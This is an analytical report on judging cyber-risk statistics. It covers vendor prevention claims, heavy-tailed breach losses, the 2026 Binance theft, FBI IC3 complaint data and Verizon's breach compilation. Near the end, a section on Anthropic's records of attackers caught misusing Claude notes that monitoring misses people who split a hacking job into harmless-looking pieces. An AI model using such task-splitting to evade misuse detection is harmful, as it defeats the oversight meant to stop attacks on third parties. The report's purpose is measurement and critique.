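A forecaster can also account for not knowing the publicity rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be one in 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 in either world. Thirteen announcements then favor the worse world by only 1.2 to 1. The number of blocked attacks differs by about half between the two worlds, and not knowing the publicity rate to within a factor of two is enough to hide most of that difference.

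### Opposite filters

Vendors see the attacks they block, while breach records contain the attacks that succeed. In the worse world, an analyst with only vendor records sees blocked attacks rise by 52% and cannot tell whether attackers tried more often or defenders caught a larger share. An analyst with only breach records sees successful attacks rise by 35% and may well conclude that defenses got worse, although the share of attempts that succeeded fell.

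With both records, the analyst could add 136,500 to 13,500 and recover the 150,000 attempts. Real records rarely add up like this. A vendor may count emails while a breach compilation counts organisations, and the two cover different populations. Neither record includes successful attacks that nobody noticed. The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 followed a breach that had begun in June, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance apparently did not know about the breach over the summer, so an analyst who combined every record available in August would have missed it.

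The two filters also distort the mix of attacks each side sees. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 crude phishing attempts and 1,000 careful intrusions, and that an AI system blocks 99% of the crude ones and 60% of the careful ones. The vendor's records then contain 990 crude attacks and 600 careful ones, so 62% are crude. The breach records contain 10 crude attacks and 400 careful ones, so 98% are careful. If the vendor cut successful phishing by another 90%, it could truthfully announce that improvement, but total breaches would fall only from 410 to 401.

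Breach records also depend on how many victims report. *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021), a statistical study of hacking breaches that became public, therefore left open whether hacking had become more frequent or companies had become more willing to report it.

### When a few events make up most of the total

The example so far treats all breaches as equal, but their sizes differ enormously. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extremely large events, though rare, make up much of the total. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, studied US data breaches made public between 2005 and September 2015, using a list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California nonprofit. The list gave the number of exposed records for 2,253 of these breaches, and the sizes spanned eight powers of ten.

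Of more than twenty standard curves, only the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, fit the breach sizes. The median malicious breach, such as a hack or an insider's theft, exposed 3,141 records. The fitted curve implies a mean of roughly 680,000, more than 200 times the median, and about 95% of malicious breaches would be smaller than the mean. In the long run, the largest 1% would account for more than four-fifths of all records exposed.

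Totals like these vary widely from year to year even when the underlying trend hasn't changed. The security firm Symantec reported that breaches rose by 62% from 2012 to 2013 and exposed records by 493%. The 493% figure included a breach that early reports put at 200 million records and later ones at 3.1 million. With that corrected, the rise was 282%. Edwards and colleagues found no trend in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade, so they simulated 10,000 sets of yearly totals using a model with no trend. The number of breaches rose by 62% in 14.0% of the simulated year-to-year changes, and exposed records rose by 282% in 17.6%.

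In these simulations, a steady problem produced a 282% jump 17.6% of the time. Even if a worsening problem always produced one, seeing the jump would multiply the odds of worsening by at most 5.7 (the likelihood ratio). The true factor is probably much smaller, since many worsening years would show no such jump.

The same spread carries over to forecasts of cost. Edwards and colleagues projected what public US breaches would cost over the next three years if nothing changed. At a flat $201 per record, the range was $8.9 billion to $179 billion, a twentyfold difference due to chance alone. A formula in which the cost per record falls as breaches get larger gave a range of $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion.

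Other researchers did find a trend. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, fitted a curve to only the large breaches and concluded that these had been getting larger. A later study, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), found that breaches above 50,000 records had not become more frequent, but hacking breaches had. Between 2005 and September 2017, hacks that exposed more than 10,000 people's data became 8% more frequent each year, and those that exposed more than a million became 19% more frequent. The studies disagree partly because each team divided the data differently, and hacking can increase while companies lose fewer laptops. They also disagree because the data are sparse. Edwards and colleagues had only 93 malicious breaches of 500,000 records or more and found no significant trend among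 them, but a modest one could easily go undetected in so few cases.

The far end of a fitted curve is the hardest part to check. The largest breach in Edwards and colleagues' data was the theft of 130 million card numbers from Heartland, a payment company, in 2009. In December 2016, a few months after their paper appeared, Yahoo disclosed a breach that turned out to affect three billion accounts. On their fitted curve, a malicious breach that large should happen about once in a thousand years. The curve probably underestimates how often very large breaches happen, though the Yahoo breach may have been bad luck. Edwards and colleagues had already noted that their largest breaches deviated from the curve.

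Many researchers instead use a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The number α is called the tail index. When α is below 1, losses ten times as large are less than ten times as rare, so each step up in size adds more to the expected total than the one before, and the mean is mathematically infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. Real losses are limited by what companies and economies have to lose, but the average of past years still predicts the next year poorly if that average jumps whenever a larger event occurs.

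Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They used a language model to group the claims into more than 150 events with at least two victims each, and measured each event's size by its number of victims. Events ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare, which corresponds to a power law with a tail index of 0.74. A log-normal curve fit about as well. The two curves differ mainly in what they predict for events larger than any yet seen, which are the ones insurers most need to forecast.

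Henderson and colleagues extrapolated the power law to an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, the 2023 mass data theft that had the most victims in their data. They estimated that such an event would happen about once in 206 years and cost up to $200 billion. When they refitted the curve to resampled data, the standard deviation of that waiting time was 621 years, so the estimate is compatible with a wait of decades or of many centuries.

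Suppose each breach in the invented example costs an amount drawn from a power law with a tail index of 0.74 and no upper limit. The better world has 41% fewer breaches than the worse one, but its total losses for the year would be higher in about 27% of comparisons, usually because it happened to suffer the largest single event. With a tail this heavy, a forecaster who knew only the year's total losses would often pick the wrong world. The forecaster could tell much more clearly from the number of breaches whether attacks were succeeding more often, though the cost would remain uncertain.

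### The Binance theft

The Binance theft shows how much one event can add to total losses. The FBI attributed it to a North Korean hacking group, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025) put all cryptocurrency thefts from January to early December 2025 at $3.41 billion. The Binance thieves took almost twice that in one day. A single theft, from the exchange Bybit, made up about 44% of the 2025 total by The Block's figures and roughly 40% according to Fortune (2025).

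One event this large can also distort an average. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the average reported loss per North Korean attack at $50 million in 2021 and $185 million in 2026. It published these figures on the weekend after the Binance theft, so the 2026 average probably includes it. If there were 40 attacks in 2026, the other 39 would average only about $28 million, less than in 2021, and the Binance theft would account for the entire reported rise. The loss from that theft may also shrink, because investigators had frozen about $3 billion of the money within days, and some of that may return to Binance.

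Five months earlier, Binance said its AI security systems had saved users $10.53 billion that they would otherwise have lost to scams (The Block, 2026: *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses*). For the first quarter of 2026 alone, it gave a figure of $1.98 billion from 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts, or about $86 each. These were mostly small attacks on customers. The thieves who struck in October targeted the company's own engineers and reached their computers through a fake job interview and a tampered advertising tool. They also used one of Binance's internal AI tools (Betz, 2026: *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*).

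Binance's claim in May may have been accurate. But the company would have published the same figure whether or not its engineers' computers were secure, so the announcement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 on that question, which mattered most for cryptocurrency losses that year. Subtracting the $6.3 billion theft from the $10.53 billion does not show that Binance's security succeeded overall, because the $10.53 billion is an estimate of what would have happened without the AI systems, and the $6.3 billion is money that left the exchange.

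News coverage of the May announcement added no independent evidence. The Block and the news site Unchained both relied on a single company statement, so a forecaster should count their articles once, because likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. The Block gave the period as the first quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2025, while Unchained gave it as the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The longer period fits better, because it gives an average of $2.1 billion a quarter, close to the $1.98 billion for the latest one. If the longer period is correct and Binance measured both figures the same way, the amount it prevented fell by about 7% in the latest quarter from the average of the previous four. That could mean that scammers tried less or that Binance caught less.

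Heavy tails are also the best argument for taking announcements seriously. If a handful of attacks cause most of the damage, stopping one of them could prevent more harm than stopping a million ordinary ones. Catching the intruders at Binance in June would have prevented the largest theft in the history of cryptocurrency. But in June the intrusion would have looked like many others, and Binance could have reported only that it had removed some malicious software from a computer. The full damage from an attack becomes visible when it succeeds, so a vendor usually cannot show that an attack it stopped would have been one of the few that cause most of the damage, even when it would have been.

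### Announcements that deserve more weight

An announcement can establish that something is possible. Before 2025, a forecaster could reasonably doubt that an AI agent would help find a flaw in widely used software while attackers were preparing to use it. Google's SQLite case made that doubt hard to defend, because the flaw and its fix are public, even though the evidence of the planned attack is not.

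Confirming that an AI capability exists may move a forecast of aggregate risk only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the capability a 50% chance of existing and thinks an announcement like Google's would appear with a probability of 90% if it exists and 5% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 18, so the announcement raises the probability that the capability exists to 95%. Suppose also that a lower-risk world has a 60% chance if the capability exists and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The probability of that world then rises only from 55% to just under 60%. It rises much less than the probability of the capability because attackers can often use the same capability. Later announcements of the same kind add almost nothing, since the forecaster was already nearly certain after the first.

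A single loss can also be the first proof that something is possible. Henderson and colleagues assumed that the largest cyber losses would always involve more than one victim, so they left single-company losses out of their model. Seven weeks after the date on their paper, a theft cost Binance 3.7 times as much as the costliest event in their period, the $1.7 billion outage that followed a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024. One theft does not show how often such losses will occur, but a model of extreme losses now has to include them.

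Reports against the reporter's interest also deserve more weight, because the reporter had a reason to keep quiet. Binance first traced the theft to one engineer's laptop and later acknowledged "additional points of breach". It also disclosed that the thieves had used Binance's own AI tool, and a company that promotes its AI security has little reason to make that up. Other parts of its account deserve less weight. Chief executive Richard Teng described a "complex attack" whose tools destroyed themselves and their traces, which may be true but also makes the company look less careless.

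Binance could hardly have hidden the theft itself. Cryptocurrency moves on public ledgers, where the tracing firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions as the thieves moved the money through some 12,000 wallets. Large thefts from exchanges are therefore among the few cyber losses that outsiders can usually see even if the victim doesn't disclose them. A rise in recorded thefts of this kind is better evidence of a real increase than a rise in reports of breaches that victims can keep quiet.

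A vendor can also make its reports informative by promising in advance to publish every case, including its failures. Suppose a vendor in the invented example protects a representative 1% of targets and publishes the outcome of every attempt against them. It should see 1,000 attempts and 80 breaches in the better world, and 1,500 attempts and 135 breaches in the worse. If it reports 135 breaches, the odds shift toward the worse world by a factor of about six million, whereas thirteen selected successes from the whole country shifted the odds by a factor of two.

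Real data would be much less decisive. A vendor's customers are not a random sample, attackers often hit many of them in one campaign, and strong protection may send attackers to other targets. The vendor would still have to promise to publish before seeing its results. Otherwise it could publish in good years and stay silent in bad ones. If it had promised, a missing report would be a warning.

A promise to publish every blocked attack but no failures would help much less, because a forecaster could not work out the number of attempts from it.

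## FBI complaint data: how the IC3 figures are built

Vendors' records leave out most of the attacks that succeed. For those, US forecasters often use data from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where victims of online crime have filed complaints with the FBI since 2000. The FBI counted 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026. Complaints rose by 17% from 2024, when there were 859,532 according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and reported losses rose by 26%.

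CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* presents reported losses as total losses in its headline, though the article notes that an unknown number of victims never report. The average loss per complaint rose only about 7%, from roughly $19,300 to $20,699. Most of the increase therefore came from the number of complaints, the part that depends most on victims' willingness to file.

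### How a complaint becomes a statistic

Filing a complaint with IC3 is voluntary. Suppose a retired teacher meets someone on a dating app who recommends an investment site, and she loses $40,000 in cryptocurrency there. She enters the FBI's figures only if she realises the site is fake, knows about IC3 and decides to file. The FBI says in its IC3 brochure that law enforcement encourages victims to file and often directs them to, so the number of complaints also depends on what police officers tell people.

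The hope of getting money back probably matters too. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen transfers in 3,900 cases, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. Victims who paid in cryptocurrency have less reason for hope. In *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (Ward, 2025), FBI official James Barnacle called the amount the bureau freezes and seizes in such cases "very, very small" next to the losses.

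IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and assign a crime type and an adjusted loss. They start from the loss the victim reported, convert foreign currency where they can, and remove duplicate complaints as far as possible. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so the teacher's case would count as either romance fraud or investment fraud, although it is both. Analysts can also attach descriptors, which are labels for the medium or tool the criminal used. Her complaint would carry the cryptocurrency descriptor and, if she mentioned AI, the AI one. Losses counted under a descriptor are also counted under a crime type, so the two sets of totals can't be added together. For example, $7.3 billion of the $11.4 billion in cryptocurrency losses is also part of the $8.6 billion in investment fraud.

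The FBI warns that crime types and losses can change as investigations proceed, and some seem to have changed while it was preparing the 2025 report. In its two sets of tables for people over 60, one complaint and $149,200 in losses appear under threats of violence in one set and under tech support fraud in the other. The FBI also lists Oregon's total losses as $193 million but its cryptocurrency losses alone as $546 million, which can't both be right. Perhaps an analyst corrected one very large claim after one of the tables was finished.

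The FBI's listed crime types add up to 768,452 complaints. The other 240,145, nearly a quarter of all complaints, appear only in the overall total, possibly because analysts don't classify every complaint. They account for about $580 million in losses, or roughly $2,400 each, far below the average. Counts by crime type therefore probably understate even the complaints that victims filed, while dollar totals by crime type are nearly complete.

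### Mostly fraud, seldom hacking

The FBI groups five crime types as cyber threats: ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), data breaches, other malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. Together they account for 10,153 complaints (1% of the total) and $518 million in losses (2.5%). Cyber-enabled fraud, which includes investment scams and fake tech support, accounts for 85% of losses.

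Some fraud begins with a break-in. Business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or imitated accounts to redirect payments, cost victims $3.0 billion. But most of the losses in IC3's total came from people who were persuaded to send the money. If AI agents such as Google's Big Sleep halved the number of successful hacks, the total might barely change, and it could rise steeply even in a year when software became much safer.

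IC3's total can leave out even the largest hacks. In February 2025 the FBI publicly blamed North Korea for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Investment fraud is the only crime type in the 2025 report with cryptocurrency losses that large, and the complaints without a listed type come to only $580 million. Unless someone filed the Bybit theft as investment fraud, the total excludes it, most likely because nobody filed a complaint. Including it would have raised the 2025 total by about 7%.

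### Complaints that mention AI

The 2025 report is the first with an "AI related" descriptor, which applies to 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3%). The FBI did not record this descriptor in earlier years, so these figures cannot show a trend.

The FBI attaches the descriptor when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to" AI. A victim might mention AI because a scammer cloned a relative's voice, because the fake investment was in an AI company, or because AI was the only explanation the victim could think of. A victim who didn't realize that AI wrote a scammer's messages would not mention it. The figure can therefore include scams that did not use AI and miss others that did. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, described the $893 million as losses "tied to AI-related scams", including voice cloning in calls that imitate a relative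 in trouble. The FBI puts losses to those calls at just over $5 million.

| Crime type | Complaints in 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Phishing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

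The share of complaints that mention AI is highest in investment fraud, where victims may watch fake celebrity videos or chat with a scammer for weeks. It is lowest in phishing, ransomware and business email compromise, where victims mostly wouldn't see AI being used, for example to write a convincing email. Some of the difference may be real, but roughly this pattern would also appear if the descriptor mostly measures what victims notice. Malware is an exception, since 42 of its 893 complaints (4.7%) mention AI.

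The FBI reaches a similar conclusion by a weaker argument. Losses in investment complaints that mention AI came to $632 million, out of $8.6 billion for all investment fraud, and the FBI concludes from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, since AI lets scammers run thousands of different conversations at once. But the gap would be the same if victims noticed every use of AI and scammers used none in the other 93% of losses. Telling these cases apart would require examining a sample of scams from the scammers' side, for example from seized computers.

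Complaints that mention AI report an average loss of about $39,900, almost twice the overall average. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, because investment fraud has a very high average loss and makes up 19% of the AI complaints but 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, complaints that mention AI average $145,000, 22% more than the $118,500 average for all investment fraud complaints. Outside it, they average about 11% more. Those smaller gaps could mean that AI makes scams more effective, or that people who lose more write longer complaints and so are more likely to mention AI.

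The descriptor also seems unsettled. The FBI reports the number of complaints with both the AI and cryptocurrency descriptors in its AI chapter and again in its cryptocurrency chapter, but one chapter gives 7,623 and the other 8,712. If the AI figure rises in the 2026 report, part of the rise may come from victims and analysts paying more attention to AI.

### Ransomware

IC3 received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32 million, or less than $9,000 per complaint. The FBI calls the loss figure "artificially low". It normally leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and what victims paid outside firms to repair their systems. Some organisations report no loss, and the figure excludes victims who went directly to an FBI field office. It therefore covers only a small part of the damage. One ransomware attack in 2025, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, did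 more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, which is more than 75 times the IC3 figure for all ransomware.

Victims usually pay ransoms in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record that can be used to check IC3's figure. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments to ransomware criminals in 2025, 25 times IC3's figure. Chainalysis counts payments from anywhere in the world, while most IC3 complaints come from the United States. But even if US victims paid only a tenth of that total, they would still have paid two and a half times what IC3 recorded.

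The trends also differ. IC3's ransomware losses fell by 79% in 2024 and rose by 159% in 2025, while Chainalysis's totals hardly changed. Chainalysis's first count of payments rose by about 1%, from $813 million for 2024 to $820 million for 2025. It raised the 2024 count to $892 million as it identified more payments, and it expects the 2025 count to grow to about $900 million. The Record reported a drop in payments because it compared the first count for 2025 with the revised count for 2024.

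The share of victims who report is rarely known, but the FBI once knew it for a single gang. From July 2022 to January 2023, it had secret access to the control panel of the ransomware group Hive and could see whom the group was attacking. At the press conference announcing the end of the operation, FBI director Christopher Wray said only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported potential problems to law enforcement, according to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023).

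At that rate, the 3,611 complaints of 2025 would represent, very roughly, 18,000 attacks. Hive was only one gang, and its victims were spread across more than 80 countries, so their reporting habits may differ from Americans'. Wray also counted reports to law enforcement generally, so the share who used IC3 was probably lower. Ransomware complaints rose by 14% from 2024 to 2025, and a rise in the reporting rate from 20% to 23% would produce that increase without any additional attacks.

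### A seventeenfold jump in phishing complaints

Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. An analyst might conclude from those numbers alone that criminals had begun a huge campaign against older Americans, perhaps with AI-written messages.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing complaints, people over 60 | 2,856 | 23,252 | 48,064 |
| Phishing complaints, everyone | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
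| Over-60s' share of complaints | 1% | 12% | 25% |
| Over-60s' share of phishing losses | 18% | 29% | 36% |

The FBI does not explain the jump in its 2025 report. Total phishing complaints fell by more than a third over the same period, so a campaign against older people could account for the jump only if phishing complaints from everyone else collapsed at the same time. The 2023 figure seems to be the odd one. People over 60 filed 20% of all complaints in 2025, so a quarter of phishing complaints is about as expected, and 1% is far too low.

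Missing ages could explain much of this. Complainants don't have to give an age, and the FBI leaves those who don't out of its age tables. In 2025 about a fifth of phishing complaints had no age. If most had none in 2023, the table for older people would have missed nearly all of their complaints. The losses fit this explanation. People over 60 accounted for 18% of phishing losses in 2023 but only 1% of complaints, so older victims who lost money apparently gave their ages, while the missing complaints mostly involved little or no loss.

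Missing ages are unlikely to explain the whole change. Reported phishing losses for everyone rose from $19 million to $216 million in the same two years, and that total doesn't depend on age. Phishing may have become more damaging, or analysts may have started to classify as phishing some cases they used to put in other categories.

Whatever its cause, the jump also affects broader figures. Complaints of all kinds from people over 60 rose by 37% in 2025, and phishing accounted for nearly half of the increase. HSToday then reported 37% as the rise in older Americans' losses, but the FBI's figure for losses was 59%.

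### Losses the FBI says it prevented

The FBI also publishes claims of prevented harm. In January 2024 it began Operation Level Up with the Secret Service to find and warn people caught in ongoing cryptocurrency investment scams. Investigators trace payments to scammers' accounts on public ledgers, work with exchanges to identify the senders, and then email or phone them. By the time of the 2025 report they had notified more than 8,000 people and, by the FBI's estimate, saved them more than $500 million. In 2025 alone they notified 3,780 people and saved them an estimated $226 million, and 78% of those people had not known that they were victims.

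WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling* gives the clearest account of what the estimate measures. David Paniwozik, an agent in Baltimore, described an earlier total of $318 million as money that "people had planned to send to the scammers". The estimate therefore seems to rest largely on what victims told agents about their plans. This fits the FBI's examples, which include a man about to take $750,000 out of his retirement account and a woman about to sell her house to invest $500,000.

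Victims' plans are an unreliable guide to what they would have lost. Some would have failed to get the loan or sell the house, and others would have discovered the fraud when they tried to withdraw money. Warnings do not always work, either. One woman told WMAR-2 News that she mistook the FBI's email for a scam, and she lost perhaps $3 million in all. But a victim's plans on the day of the call may also understate the loss, because scammers keep asking for more.

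The estimate is at least plausible. It comes to about $60,000 per person notified in 2025, while the average complaint about cryptocurrency investment fraud reported a loss of $117,000. It has also stayed fairly steady, as Justice Department figures for the period up to June 2025, summarised by the law firm Orrick (2025), work out at $62,000 per person. The FBI could test the estimate by comparing people it warned with similar people it identified but could not reach.

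Even if the estimate is exactly right, it barely changes the assessment of aggregate risk. Reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud were $7.2 billion in 2025, about 32 times the savings claimed for Level Up that year, and those losses rose by 25% while the operation was running. Level Up may also add to the complaint count, because agents tell the people they call how to file a report, and most of those people didn't know they had anything to report. But this effect is small, and the FBI notified slightly fewer people in 2025 than in 2024, so the notifications can't explain the 48% rise in these complaints.

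The U.S. Department of Justice made a similar claim about the Hive operation, saying that by giving victims the keys to unlock their files, the FBI had spared them from paying $130 million "in ransom demanded". But many victims refuse to pay or negotiate a lower price. Chainalysis found that only 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025. If the same share of the $130 million would have been paid, the saving was about $36 million, though the rate was probably higher in 2022. The claim also leaves out the weeks of lost work that the keys may have saved, which could be worth more than the ransoms. The FBI has no product to sell, but its estimates of prevented harm have the same counterfactual problem as Binance's and Microsoft's.

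### A partial floor

IC3's totals are best read as a rough lower limit on losses to online crime among the people who might complain, because most of the errors make the totals too low. Some errors do inflate them, since victims can overstate their losses. The FBI also warns that the $1.4 billion in losses from recovery scams, in which criminals charge victims for help getting their money back, may include what those victims lost in the original scam.

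Reported losses are a floor, and estimating the total requires knowing how much goes unreported. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) scales up the FBI's 2024 data using research on under-reporting, including findings from the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics. If people who lose $100,000 report more often than people who lose $100, applying a single multiplier to dollar losses would overcount the large losses, which make up most of the total.

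The floor on losses can also rise because victims report more of them. Reported losses rose in 21 of the 25 crime types that the FBI tracked in both 2024 and 2025, which could reflect growth in crime or a general increase in reporting. Sources that depend on different people's decisions, such as blockchain tracing, give a better check. Victim surveys and breach compilations do too, though each has gaps.

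A forecaster can use IC3 data to reject estimates that are too low. Anyone who puts yearly losses to business email compromise well below $3 billion has to explain why victims reported that much. The data are also good for predicting the FBI's next total, as long as the forecaster doesn't confuse that total with what criminals actually took. A single case could make the two differ widely in 2026. Thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance in October, equal to 30% of all the losses reported to IC3 in 2025. If nobody files a complaint about it, the FBI's total will probably leave it out, as the 2025 total seems to have left out the Bybit theft.

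## Breach compilations and mandatory disclosure

The FBI's complaint data mostly describe fraud against individuals. For break-ins at organisations, forecasters rely on compilations of case files from many security firms, insurers and police forces, and on reports that victims are legally required to make. The totals can change whenever the contributors or the reporting rules change.

### How Verizon assembles its report

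Verizon, the telecoms company that publishes the best-known compilation, is also a vendor, since it investigates breaches for paying clients and sells protection against attacks. Its 2026 report covers attacks between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, and the 22,000 breaches are among more than 31,000 incidents in the report. Besides its own investigations, Verizon used public disclosures and data from nearly a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers, the US Secret Service and the FBI's IC3. Because IC3 contributes data, the FBI's and Verizon's figures are not fully independent evidence when they rise together.

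Contributors describe attacks in their own terms, so each case is coded in a common scheme called VERIS, either by the contributor or by Verizon. The codes cover who attacked, what they did, which asset they affected (such as a mail server or a deceived employee) and whether data leaked, changed or became unavailable.

Verizon then filters cases for quality. An incident needs at least seven coded details across 34 fields and at least one known category of action, such as hacking or malware. Verizon waives the seven-detail rule for confirmed breaches and for attacks that flood a website with traffic. It drops cases that harmed only private individuals, so a retired teacher who lost $40,000 to a fake investment site could appear in IC3's total but not in Verizon's.

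The filter probably favours victims who investigate. A large company that hires a forensic firm will end up with dozens of recorded details. A small shop that wipes its computers and restores a backup may never learn whether data was taken, so its case remains classified as an incident rather than a breach, and it is unlikely to have seven details to report.

For the 2026 edition, Verizon also added contributors and gathered more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on the activity of ransomware gangs. These changes probably account for some of the growth in recorded breaches, and they could also affect the mix of breaches. Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, up from 44%, but Verizon warns that very common attack types may be overrepresented because examples are easy to find.

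In its methodology appendix, Verizon calls its data a "sample of convenience", does not claim that it represents all breaches, and leaves causal questions to randomized trials. The report gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, but that covers only random sampling error. If contributors see few small charities, adding another 20,000 cases from the same contributors would shrink the margin without making the sample more representative.

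### A share is not a probability

The 48% figure is ransomware's share of the breaches that reached a contributor, and the data do not include blocked attacks. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the report, says it is a common mistake to read the figure as a company's chance of a ransomware attack.

To turn the share into a probability, a forecaster needs a separate estimate of how often companies are breached. If one company in 50 suffers a breach each year and 48% of those breaches involve ransomware, a company's yearly chance of a ransomware breach is 48% of 2%, or a little under 1%. If one company in ten were breached each year, the chance would be nearly 5%, and Verizon's figure would still be 48%.

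Changes in shares are just as easy to misread. In the 2026 report, exploited software flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches not caused by employees' errors or misuse, up from 20% a year earlier, making them the most common entry route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 breaches began with an exploited flaw. If the next year 200 breaches again begin that way but breaches by every other route fall from 800 to 445, the flaws' share rises from 20% to 31%, even though the number of breaches through flaws hasn't changed and total breaches have fallen by more than a third.

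The same shares could also come from a much worse year. If breaches by other routes stayed at 800 and breaches through flaws rose to 360, the share would again be 31%. Verizon recorded more breaches overall, so the number that began with a flaw must have grown too, and the slower patching it reports makes a real increase plausible. But one criminal campaign can use a single flaw against hundreds of companies, and Verizon now collects such campaigns in bulk. The shares don't show how much of the rise came from more attacks and how much from Verizon's broader collection.

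Credential abuse (logging in with stolen or guessed passwords) fell from 22% of entry routes to 13%, partly because Verizon changed its categories. In 2026 it began to track pretexting as a separate entry route. In pretexting, an attacker talks someone into helping, for example by phoning an IT help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a password. Some of these cases would previously have counted as credential abuse. Verizon calculates that the 2026 figure would have been 16% without the new category.

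The rise in exploited flaws explains part of the remaining drop. Their share grew from 20% to 31%, so the combined share of all other routes fell from 80% to 69%. If credential abuse had kept the same proportion of those other routes, it would have gone from 22% to about 19%. So of the nine-point drop, roughly three points come from the new category, three come from the growth in exploited flaws, and three could reflect a real decline relative to other methods. Credential abuse is also still the most common method when counted at any stage of a breach, appearing in 39% of cases.

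Network equipment such as routers is a smaller example. Its share of breaches was 0.3% in the 2025 edition and 5% in the 2026 edition, but part of that seventeenfold difference comes from a change in how Verizon codes devices used for remote access. Verizon now puts the earlier figure at 1.5%, so the share still more than tripled.

### The attackers Anthropic caught

Verizon's evidence that attackers mostly use AI for familiar techniques comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rather than from Verizon's collection of breaches. Anthropic supplied data on 793 people or groups that it had caught using its models for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. It matched their requests to ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques kept by the nonprofit MITRE. The median was 15 techniques per attacker, and a few attackers reached 40 or 50.

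To measure how unusual the techniques were, Verizon counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that MITRE lists for each one. The median was 55. Rare techniques, those with at most one such program or tool, made up under 2.5% of the 9,897 observations.

Verizon's conclusion about familiar techniques is plausible, but the way Anthropic and Verizon selected and classified the data would favour it even if some attackers were doing something new. Anthropic could include only attackers it caught using its own service. The data would miss anyone who ran an open-weight model on a private server, or who escaped notice by splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces. Skilled attackers are probably better at both. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 as high or critical risk, which could mean that dangerous users are rare or that they are hard to catch.

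Anthropic could record only techniques already in MITRE's catalog, so a completely new one would have to go under the nearest existing heading or be left out. Verizon acknowledges this and says that "rare" here means uncommon within the catalog, not new. The median of 15 covers only attackers whose behaviour Anthropic had enough data to analyse. That rule would probably exclude someone who asked two questions and left, which pushes the median up.

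The data also don't show whether any of these attackers succeeded. Verizon tried to fill this gap by comparing the two datasets. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, but its share of entry routes in actual breaches had barely changed in several years and was 16% in the latest report. Verizon suggested that AI might not be making phishing more successful against organisations. But phishing's share of breaches can stay the same even when more phishing attacks succeed. If AI had doubled the number of successful phishing attacks while breaches by every other route also doubled, phishing's share would still have been 16%.

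### Companies' filings compared with the news

Disclosure laws should reduce the number of victims who keep quiet. To see how far they do, *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting* (Hajizada and Moore, 2023) compares three public records of attacks on US-listed companies from 2017 to 2022: annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets; breach reports that health-care organisations must make to the Department of Health and Human Services; and media reports collected by Hackmageddon, a volunteer project.

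Hackmageddon averaged 1,783 records a year, but most concerned governments, private firms or individual users. After removing these, the researchers had 110 attacks on 103 listed companies. They found only 46 of the attacks (42%) in those companies' annual reports. The other 64 were already public, so secrecy cannot explain why the companies left them out.

Some of the 64 omissions may have been legitimate. In those years the SEC issued guidance on disclosing cyberattacks, and companies decided for themselves which ones mattered to investors. A leak of 50,000 email addresses can make the news without affecting the value of a company worth $100 billion. Even so, an analyst who relied on annual reports would have missed more than half of the attacks in the news.

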